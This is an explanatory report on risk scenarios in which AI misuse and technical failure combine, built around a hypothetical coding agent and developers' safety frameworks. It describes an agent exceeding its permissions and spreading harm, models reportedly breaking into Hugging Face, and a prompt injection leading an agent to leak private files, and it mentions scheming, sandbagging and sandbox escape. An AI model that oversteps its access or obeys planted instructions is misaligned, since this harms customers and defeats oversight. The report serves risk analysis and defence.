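# Building risk scenarios in which AI misuse and technical failure coincide

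## Risk scenarios and what they are made of

A risk scenario describes a sequence of events and conditions that could lead from a source of danger to harm, such as injury or loss. Nuclear engineers have used such scenarios to analyse reactors since the 1970s, and companies that develop advanced AI models now write them to judge what a new model might contribute to severe harm. Some scenarios centre on misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Others centre on technical failure, in which a model, a safeguard or a surrounding system does not do what its developer intended. A combined scenario contains both, and the harm would be much smaller or would not happen if either were absent.

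### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. The definition in Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, has lasted nonetheless, and writers on AI risk now build on it. Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

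One set of answers makes a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩, where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. Kaplan's miniature example is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01 per cent, which would cost $100,000, injure two people and embarrass the owner. The risk is the set of all such triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the popular formula that risk is probability times consequence. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars and a one-in-ten chance of losing ten thousand both come to a thousand dollars, yet few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick therefore keep probability and consequence separate. An analyst can sort the scenarios from mildest to worst and, for each one, add its probability to those of all the worse scenarios (Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N). Plotted against damage, these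 sums form a curve that shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage.

They also separate risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it on the Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it. For AI, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the hazard is often a capability, property or tendency of a model. A model that can write malicious code is therefore a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on who uses it and what safeguards protect potential victims.

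A list of risk scenarios can be incomplete. Critics of an early study of reactor safety complained that possible accidents are endless, so every analysis omits some, and the omitted ones were what worried them. Kaplan and Garrick conceded this and added a last category, s_N+1, for every scenario nobody has thought of. Analysts can weigh evidence about its probability as they would for any other category. They always have one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet, since it would otherwise be listed separately. This evidence is weak for AI, because the systems are new and there has been little time for anything to happen. Combinations of misuse and failure are also easy to leave in this category, because some analysts list attacks and others list malfunctions, and neither group has to consider the two together.

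### Five parts, and a case

"Fire" or "cyberattack" names a scenario without describing it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, ask for five things:

1. the initiating hazard or threat;
2. the preconditions in the surroundings;
3. the intermediate events in causal order, human actions and technical states alike;
4. the barriers, meaning safeguards that can stop the scenario before harm occurs, and the points where each may hold or fail;
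5. the final harm.

Kaplan advises beginning with the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes right. In a hypothetical case, a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and installs software changes on its own, to maintain software for many customers. A customer logs in and asks for a change. The agent makes the change in that customer's software only, automatic alerts warn staff of anything unusual, and the update goes out.

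The initiating threat is a criminal who has stolen one customer's account and uses it to request a harmful change. Two preconditions were already in place. One agent serves all the customers, and its credentials give it access to every customer's software, even though the company's rules limit it to the software of whoever made the request.

The agent assumes the request is ordinary and makes the change. It finds that other customers use the same component and, against its rules, installs the change there too, and the updates go out. The criminal never asked for the change to be installed for other customers and may not know they exist.

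Four barriers could have stopped the attack. The login check failed because the stolen account was real. The agent's training to refuse harmful requests failed because the request looked routine. The rule about staying with one customer failed because nothing enforced it. The alerts that would have caught the spread were off. The final harm is the loss of data and service at the many firms where the criminal's change runs, which lasts until someone finds and removes it.

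This is a combined scenario because it needs both the criminal, who introduces the harmful change, and the failures in the agent and the alerts, which let the damage spread beyond one customer. If the alerts had been on and staff had halted the updates in time, the same start would have led to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A writer who left out the barriers would miss this branch and the clearest hint about what to fix.

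The case also represents a whole class of similar cases, since the rest of the story is the same whether the criminal bought the password or guessed it. Kaplan and Garrick treated their scenarios this way too. Their "pipe break" scenario covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage.

### What the person, the model and the setting contribute

The difference between misuse and technical failure depends largely on who, if anyone, intends harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts risks this way because the remedies differ. It defines misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It also distinguishes two kinds of what this report calls technical failure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.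 In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. This report also counts broken safeguards, such as the silent alerts, as technical failures.

The coding agent's overreach could be misalignment, if it registered the rule and went ahead anyway, or a mistake, if it took the other customers' software to be part of the job. The harm is the same in both cases, but the remedy may differ. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, to help a lot against mistakes. For misalignment, they rely on better oversight during training and on controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

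They add that the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself outside its developer's control. They would mainly address such combinations by applying the remedies for each component, and they leave remedies specific to combinations to future work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, likewise allows for cascades in which misuse enables misalignment.

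Three more terms describe the AI system's part in a scenario. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI providers, uses all three. A capability is what a model can do, a propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice, and an affordance is what its setting lets it do through tools, permissions and access.

Capability is the most familiar part of a risk scenario, but it depends on who holds the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), outsiders can train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore assesses such a model by the capabilities a well-resourced outsider could draw out of it, which may exceed those it shows on release.

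More capability can only help with a task, but too much or too little of a propensity, such as risk aversion, can hurt performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 (expected winnings of $15) and a 1 per cent chance of $500 (expected winnings of $5). A timid system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the last. Only a moderately risk-averse system takes the second, which has the highest expected winnings.

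For a capability θ, the chance of success is modelled as σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. For a propensity, two such curves are multiplied, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and the product is rescaled. The result is a hill-shaped curve that peaks midway between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

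They tried this on six families of language models. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. The tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion or a preference for red over blue, so a developer cannot use the result to estimate how often an agent will break its rules. The hill shape still seems right for the coding agent. With no initiative, the agent would be useless for maintenance. With a little, it repairs the same fault elsewhere in the customer's software, and with too much it goes on to repair the fault in other people's software.

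*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats capability as a ceiling, and how close a system comes to it depends partly on the system's affordances, which permissions can narrow. Affordances matter more for agents than for chatbots because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses, agents act directly on the systems they connect to. The first of its ten principles for managing agents is least privilege, which means that an agent gets only the access its task requires. Credentials that gave access to one customer's software at a time would have stopped the spread to other customers, whatever the coding agent was inclined to do, but they would not have protected the first customer.

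### Forecasts, threat models, thresholds and safety cases

Several other documents and statements resemble scenarios but serve different purposes. A forecast states how likely an event is, often by a given date. Later events can show whether a forecaster's probabilities were accurate, but a forecast cannot show how the event would come about. The coding-agent scenario does not claim that such an event will happen this year, and the company could learn from it even if the event never happened.

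A threat model comes closer. It describes who could cause a harm, by what route and with what means. Touzet and colleagues class threat modelling as the kind of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that writers on AI alignment also apply the term to dangers from the AI system itself, roughly what safety engineers call a hazardous event. In the adversarial sense, a threat model can show where an attacker could get in, but it cannot account for harm that no attacker planned. Here it would cover the criminal and the stolen account and might well stop at the first customer.

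A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a rule under which the developer will strengthen security, controls on use and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing a threshold shows that a model can do something dangerous under test, but it cannot show that harm will follow, because the test does not cover attackers, targets and barriers. For example, no coding test would have revealed the over-broad credentials. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and they complain that most published estimates of AI risk go no further than such scores.

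A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It lays out the basis for a claim of safety but cannot show that every route to harm has been considered. Good practice is to look for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail. Even so, Touzet and colleagues share the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's worry that people who set out to prove safety overlook the evidence against it. They want scenarios to inform safety cases but not to be replaced by them. For example, the company with the coding agent might well argue that its system is safe because alerts would expose any unusual change, and the scenario provides a defeater for that argument.

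### Why past data give little help

For common accidents, analysts can estimate the probability, the middle term of the triplet, from records of past events. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the example of flight data in civil aviation and describes substitutes for when such data are scarce. For the first nuclear power plants, the best available evidence was experience with the US Navy's submarine reactors, which had some similar parts. Engineers test model buildings on a shaking table to learn how real ones would withstand an earthquake. When no such evidence is available, analysts ask experts.

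All of these provide less information about the coding agent. Nobody has records of enough such cases to calculate a rate. Companies do have records of stolen accounts and of alerts left off, but separate counts don't show how often the two coincide, especially when a single event, called a common cause, leads to both. Laboratory tests can measure how often an agent oversteps its rules, but only under laboratory conditions. Touzet and colleagues call realistic test environments intractable, and the next model may behave differently from the one in the records. Paté-Cornell notes more generally that past events may not represent future ones.

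The gap is widest for the most severe harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes real-world exposure to catastrophic AI risks as limited, with evidence mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds a lack of evidence even on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. Kaplan and Garrick thought probability was the right tool when evidence is this scarce, because they took it to express a degree of confidence, which requires no repeated trials. Whether such numbers help is disputed, but anyone who assigns one to the coding-agent case today is reporting how confident they are, with almost no frequencies to check it against.

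## Scenarios in developers' published risk assessments

AI developers write risk scenarios partly because regulators ask for them. The fullest request is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Following this voluntary chapter is one way to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who chaired its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

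Many of these companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which are standing policies on severe risks, and model reports, which apply those policies to particular models.

### What the EU code requires

The chapter covers "systemic risks", which arise from capabilities that only the most advanced models have, could significantly affect the European market, and can spread through the many products that use a model. Under Measure 2.1, a developer lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking into account known incidents and near misses, and decides which are systemic. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation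 of large populations or important decision-makers.

Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires the developer to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk on the list. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be "appropriate". The glossary adds only that a scenario is one in which a systemic risk from the model might materialise. It mentions none of the five parts that Touzet and colleagues ask for, so it does not rule out a one-line scenario. The main constraint is the definition of "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment.

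Measure 3.3 also requires the developer to model each risk with state-of-the-art methods, building on the scenarios. The glossary defines this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. In the coding-agent case, "a criminal uses the agent to damage many firms" might pass as a scenario, but a pathway would have to run from the stolen account through the over-broad credentials to the silent alerts.

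Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. A developer may give numbers, such as a percentage range and a range of losses in euros, but words are enough. The code's examples include a "moderate" rating and "unlikely" paired with "high" impact. This is lenient, but words may also be more honest than numbers for events with almost no record.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It normally uses tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may also consider propensities or risk estimates. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether safeguards will work. The code's examples are safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". This comes close to asking developers to consider misuse and technical failure together, as in the coding-agent case, where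 the criminal got past one safeguard while another was off. But a developer can add a margin without describing any event that would use it up.

The results go into a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the results of risk identification, which includes scenarios, though the measure does not list them by name. The developer must also explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their systems, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Developers may remove sensitive material from the summary.

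### Whether a scenario has to cross risks

At almost every step, the code has developers treat each risk separately, writing scenarios for it, modelling it and setting tiers for it. It does not expressly require a scenario that spans more than one risk. On a plain reading, a company could satisfy the wording of Measure 2.2 with one file of cyberattack scenarios and another of loss-of-control scenarios, with no overlap between them.

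Two other passages, however, support considering risks together. An appendix lists "compounding or cascading" as a characteristic of systemic risk, meaning that one risk can trigger others or set off a chain reaction. The developer considers this characteristic when deciding which risks are systemic, and Measure 3.3 requires its modelling to take into account what it learned at that stage. Measure 4.1 also requires a judgment of overall risk, which is hard to make without knowing whether the separate risks worsen one another. But the code does not prescribe how to combine them, so a developer might check only that each risk falls within its own limit and then declare the total acceptable.

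The code also tells signatories to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. So although the risk-by-risk reading fits the wording, a developer that knew of a dangerous route from one risk to another could hardly call its scenarios "appropriate" if they left that route out. The measure's real weakness is that a developer could defend the same omission more easily if it had never looked for connections.

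The code also leaves room for scenarios that combine misuse with technical failure within a single listed risk, although it doesn't expressly require these either. The coding-agent case could fall entirely under cyber offence, with the agent's overreach as one step in the attack. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers accidents as well as attacks.

The requirements are more specific after a serious incident, when the developer must report the chain of events and analyse the root causes, including the inputs to the model and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. If the coding-agent case counted as a serious incident, the developer would have to cover both the criminal's request and the failed safeguards in one account. No measure expressly requires such an account before an incident.

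According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law doesn't require developers to write scenarios, and it may slightly discourage them from promising detailed ones, because a company that breaks such a promise could be fined.

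### Meta works backwards from the harm

Meta gives scenarios a more prominent place than any other large developer does. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, identifies catastrophic outcomes in three domains: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. For each outcome, Meta develops threat scenarios that could lead to it and identifies the capabilities that would make each scenario possible. When a scenario involves human attackers, Meta considers states and other groups, and separates highly skilled attackers from unskilled ones.

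Meta holds workshops in which experts look for new outcomes and scenarios. Some of the experts are from outside the company, including, for certain risks, government officials who have knowledge that Meta lacks. Meta then designs tests for each new scenario, so the scenarios determine what staff measure. A company that starts from a standard set of tests may never measure what matters in an unusual case.

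Meta also uses the scenarios to decide when to act. The earlier version, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, set the threshold at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, while the new version sets it at whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. If a model meets the new threshold, Meta says it will go ahead only once safeguards are defined, in place and validated.

The new test suits combined scenarios better. A criminal can damage a company's software without AI, so Meta might have argued under the old test that a coding agent did not uniquely enable the attack. Under the new test, Meta would find it much harder to argue that the agent made no substantial contribution when the agent itself spread the damage to other customers. Reviewers could still disagree about whether an agent contributed "substantially" if it only saved the criminal some time.

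Meta uses the scenarios twice. It first assesses a model without safeguards and assigns a risk level. Before release, it usually runs another threat-modelling exercise to judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place, drawing on tests of those safeguards and on incidents involving other models. This second exercise is a natural place to consider an attack that happens while a safeguard is failing.

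The arrangement by domain does not encourage that question. Attackers appear mainly in the chemical, biological and cyber domains, while a model that acts against its instructions falls under loss of control. Meta's preparedness reports on individual models give the risk assessment for each domain. They also cover how well a model resists manipulation by users and whether training has encouraged scheming (covertly working against its developers) or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour). One report could therefore contain every element of a combined scenario without anyone having put them together.

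### OpenAI starts from capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead starts from three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches a level such as "High" or "Critical" in a category, OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards. The company was still using this framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

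OpenAI explains that a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description supplies only part of a scenario. It specifies a capability and a class of targets and hints at affordances, but omits who would start the attack, what barriers might stop it and what damage would follow. It would fit a model working for a criminal as well as one acting against its developer's wishes.

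*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the scenarios that Meta and OpenAI attached to their 2025 thresholds "generalised harm scenarios". The paper objects that such scenarios mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside circumstances, such as which attackers are active. Without a concrete sequence of events, it is hard to explain why a particular safeguard is needed or how strong it must be. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's thresholds than to Meta's method, which at least distinguishes between kinds of attacker.

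One OpenAI rule depends on a combination of two capabilities, rather than of misuse and technical failure. In February 2026, safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to implement required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown that ability.

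A skill useful to criminals is more dangerous in a system that can act alone and might not follow instructions, and the rule reflects this. But it names two conditions without describing the event they are meant to prevent. A scenario would have specified how long the model would have to work unsupervised, with what access, and what it would do in that time, and both sides could have checked those details. The question became practical soon afterwards, in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune noted that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet the standard for autonomy.

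OpenAI said the next month that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes an approach that relies much more on barriers. OpenAI now prepares safety cases and reviews its models and safeguards at three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Alignment and controls on the wider system matter more once the model has broader access.

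At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is closer to a full scenario than a capability threshold, because it considers affordances and what happens when one barrier fails. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A version of this exercise that combined misuse with technical failure would add an outsider trying to help the models.

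OpenAI's public account of Astra, *Path to Astra*, still covers misuse and technical failure separately, with one section on robustness against cyber abuse and another on alignment and monitoring. The split is practical because different teams use different methods on the two problems. But a weakness in monitoring can affect both, and readers have to piece together how much from the two sections.

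### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind openly treat misuse and technical failure separately, and would handle a combination mainly by applying the remedies for each. Google's 2025 framework also relies on capability tests to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

Work on cyberattacks by Google DeepMind's Rodriguez and colleagues is much more detailed than a threshold. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, the researchers choose representative attacks, divide each into a chain of steps and find the bottlenecks, the steps that cost attackers most. They then estimate how much AI would reduce those costs. This gives a developer a specific reason to test one skill rather than another, because help with a bottleneck can make a whole attack practical, while help with other steps changes little.

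The method assumes a model that does what the attacker wants, so it would probably miss the spread in the coding-agent case. Searching for the attacker's bottlenecks would not reveal the agent's overreach, though an analyst could add it as an extra branch.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also tied safeguards to capability tests in areas such as weapons and AI research and development. Unlike in a pure threshold system, Anthropic explicitly weighed risks against benefits when it set its deployment standards. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports under a policy it adopted in 2026, so comparisons based on the 2025 policy, including the scores below, do not describe its current approach.

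### What outside evaluators found

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score.

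They place risk modelling under risk identification, along with classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. They consider a framework good if it explains how risks turn into harm and uses that explanation to justify its thresholds. Each threshold should pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that safeguards must reach once that sign appears. The risk model should show why reaching the standard keeps the remaining risk within a limit the company has stated in advance.

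For the coding agent, the sign of danger might be that it can install changes across many systems without help. The standard might be that alerts catch a given share of changes outside the customer's own software. A scenario would then have to show why that share is high enough, which would depend on how quickly the harm spreads and how long staff take to respond.

The median company scored 16 per cent for risk identification. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion. For risk identification, the ceiling was 47 per cent. For risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk limits and thresholds, the median was 17 per cent and the ceiling was 39 per cent, the lowest ceiling of the four areas they examined. The ceiling for governance was 75 per cent. They suggest this may be because companies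 can copy governance from other industries but must still develop some of the methods for analysing AI risk.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Two narrower results matter more for combined scenarios. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories. Such frameworks are likely to miss cases that fall between categories. Every company also scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, developers cannot use even an excellent scenario to judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

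The percentages measure whether a commitment appears in a document, which may differ from what the company does, and they involve subjective judgment. The evaluators say low scores may be natural because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. SaferAI's researchers also helped write the standard. One of them, Henry Papadatos, co-wrote both Touzet and colleagues' paper on risk modelling and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Agreement among these three works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

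In *Open Problems* (April 2026), Ziosi and colleagues reported that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on some propensities, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The frameworks pay less systematic attention to affordances and deployment context, so they can obscure the effects of a company's choices about access, configuration and connections to other systems. In the coding-agent case, those choices determined whether one customer or all of them were harmed.

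They classify this gap as a failure to apply what people already know. They put modelling interdependencies, meaning how sources of risk combine and spread, in a different class, where experts have not yet agreed on methods. A developer could therefore start listing permissions, tools and alerts in its scenarios now, but it has no agreed method for working out how they interact with an attacker and an unreliable model.

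*Open Problems* cites 2025 frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI for this finding. Some newer documents account for affordances. Meta assesses a model together with the tools available in its proposed deployment, and promises to update a report if it later gives the model more affordances. OpenAI also considers capabilities and access together in its newer reviews.

### Why the scope is narrow and the detail scarce

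The two main reasons developers give for covering so few risks are priority and difficulty of measurement. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Meta lists some possible catastrophes separately because it cannot yet measure them rigorously and wants more research and threat modelling first. It handles less severe risks through other company processes.

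Both reasons are sensible, since a few well-tested scenarios can be more useful than a long list that nobody has time to examine. But they also put combined scenarios at a disadvantage. A developer cannot rank a combined scenario among the most important risks until someone has analysed it, and no single test produces a score for an event that involves a criminal, an agent and a broken alert. If developers choose what to examine by how easily they can measure it, they will tend to postpone combined scenarios.

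Developers also control only some of the conditions that make such a scenario possible. The company that runs the coding agent, rather than the one that trained the underlying model, issued the credentials and left the alerts off. Ziosi and colleagues note that many harms emerge only after other firms have built a model into their products, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for the points where systems connect. The EU code addresses this by asking developers to consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A model developer could foresee that some customer would grant too much access, even without knowing which one.

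Some of the detail is missing because companies withhold it. Meta may remove trade secrets and anything the law requires it to withhold, and it promises to explain the removals as far as it can without creating undue risk. Under the EU code, companies may cut material from public summaries if publishing it would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The AI Office sees the full report, unless national security law requires cuts.

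The security argument against publication is especially strong for combined scenarios, because a complete one would show an attacker which safeguards are likely to fail and in what order. Engineers need the same detail to repair the system. Outsiders cannot conclude from the absence of combined scenarios in public documents that developers have none, and they cannot judge the quality of scenarios that a developer only says it has. Stelling and colleagues add that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it harder to tell what a company has committed itself to do.

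Developers can still publish much of a scenario's structure. The coding-agent case shows which permissions and barriers mattered without helping a criminal attack any particular company. An outside reviewer could use it to ask whether a developer had considered the same combination of misuse and technical failure.

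## How misuse and technical failure combine

Misuse and technical failure can combine in four main ways. One can enable the other, hide it, or make its harm worse, or both can have the same cause. Knowing which of these applies gives an analyst a better idea of what to fix.

### Four relations

Misuse enables a technical failure, or a failure enables misuse, when the second event could not have happened or succeeded without the first. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone planted instructions where an AI agent would read them, and the agent followed them, read private files and published their contents. Here the misuse led to the failure. A failure can also enable misuse, as when a faulty update removes a login check and lets a criminal in.

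Misuse and technical failure can each make the other harder to notice. For example, if a badly tuned monitor raises hundreds of false alarms a day, staff learn to dismiss them and may dismiss the alarm for a real intrusion too. In the other direction, a criminal who deletes logs to avoid detection may also delete the only record that an AI agent has been exceeding its permissions. This delays the response, which matters most when the harm keeps growing until somebody steps in.

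A technical failure can make the harm from misuse worse, as the coding agent's overreach did. Misuse can also make the harm from a failure worse. If a hospital's backups have stopped working without anyone noticing, it may lose a few files when a disk breaks, but it may lose everything in a ransomware attack.

Misuse and failure have a common cause when one event causes both or makes both more likely. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its coding agent overnight. The new model is more capable, so criminals have more reason to hijack it. Meanwhile, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the monitoring still reflects the old model's behaviour and may miss the new one's errors. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other.

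Misuse and technical failure can be related in several ways within a single scenario. In the coding-agent case, the agent's failure to refuse enabled the misuse, its overreach increased the harm, and the alerts' failure to go off kept the misuse hidden.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares fourteen methods for analysing safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attacks) together, using four interactions between the two. One may depend on the other, or they may reinforce each other, conflict, or be unconnected. These interactions mostly concern protective measures, while the relations between misuse and failure concern harmful events.

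The standard example of a conflict is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Such conflicts matter when someone proposes a repair. For example, limiting the coding agent's credentials to one customer at a time would slow it down in an emergency when every customer needs the same fix. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood", and none of the fourteen methods had notation designed for it. No list of relations is yet known to be complete.

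### Cases at the boundary

Suppose a user disguises a request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and an automated filter lets it through. In Touzet and colleagues' version of this case, a person who could have overridden the filter also reacts too late. The user is misusing the model, and the filter is not working as its developer intended, so the event is both misuse and technical failure.

If every safeguard that gives way counts as a technical failure, nearly every successful misuse of a protected model becomes a combined scenario, and the label no longer identifies unusual cases. Analysts can keep the label useful by recording what caused each failure. The filter failed because the user disguised the request, whereas the staff would have been slow whoever had sent it. This difference affects any estimate of risk, because a determined user can raise the chance of getting past the filter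 by trying more disguises, but the disguises alone will not make the staff slower.

If the developer had released the model without a filter and never meant it to refuse such requests, the same event would be misuse alone, because nothing failed to work as intended. A developer could therefore reduce its count of technical failures by setting out to build fewer safeguards. This makes the classification a poor guide to blame, though it still helps analysts find causes.

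A model can also go further than its malicious user wanted. Suppose the criminal asked the coding agent to damage one firm and it damaged forty. The damage to the first firm is misuse, but the damage to the other thirty-nine results from a technical failure, because neither the criminal nor the developer asked for it. If the criminal had told the agent to spread the change as widely as possible, the wider damage would also be misuse, enabled by the agent's breach of its permissions. If the request was vague, such as "do serious damage", the analyst may have to write both versions of the scenario.

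Some failures make misuse less harmful, as when a model bungles an attack. Such a case is not a combined scenario, because the failure reduced the harm rather than contributing to it. Developers should still be wary of relying on such failures to limit misuse, since a more competent model would not make them.

### Working back from the harm

Engineers derive combinations of causes from diagrams, because people who think them up one at a time will miss some. One such diagram, the fault tree, starts with the harm (the "top event") and works back to its causes through two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that every cause under it must occur, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. The analyst keeps dividing causes until they reach "basic events", which need no further explanation.

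Engineers developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set it out for the US nuclear regulator. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that it discouraged the agency from doing more calculations of this kind until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

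For the coding agent, the top event is that a harmful change keeps running at many firms. The change might come from the criminal or from an ordinary bug that the agent wrote itself. The alerts might be silent because staff left them off or because an intruder switched them off. The tree then amounts to this:

harm = (criminal's change OR agent's own bug) AND agent exceeds its permissions AND (alerts left off OR alerts switched off by an intruder)

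Working through the gates gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that suffice for the harm. There are four:

- criminal's change, permissions exceeded, alerts left off;
- criminal's change, permissions exceeded, alerts switched off;
- agent's own bug, permissions exceeded, alerts left off;
- agent's own bug, permissions exceeded, alerts switched off.

Only the set that combines the agent's own bug with alerts left off involves no misuse. In another set, which few people would have thought of, an intruder switches off the alerts for some unrelated purpose, perhaps to steal data, and an ordinary bug then spreads unnoticed. Fault trees are useful for combined scenarios mainly because they produce such mixtures mechanically. The agent exceeds its permissions in all four sets, so a limit that it could not exceed would block them all.

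### Working forward through the barriers

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether it holds or fails. It shows enlarged harm better than a fault tree because its branches can end in different amounts of damage, while a fault tree has a single top event.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the coding agent accepts a malicious request with probability 0.1, then exceeds its permissions with probability 0.05, and that the alerts fail with probability 0.02. Out of 10,000 malicious requests, the agent refuses 9,000. Of the 1,000 it accepts, 950 harm only the customer whose account the criminal used. In the other 50 cases, the change starts to spread, and the alerts stop it 49 times. The remaining request damages many firms, so the probability of that outcome is 0.0001.

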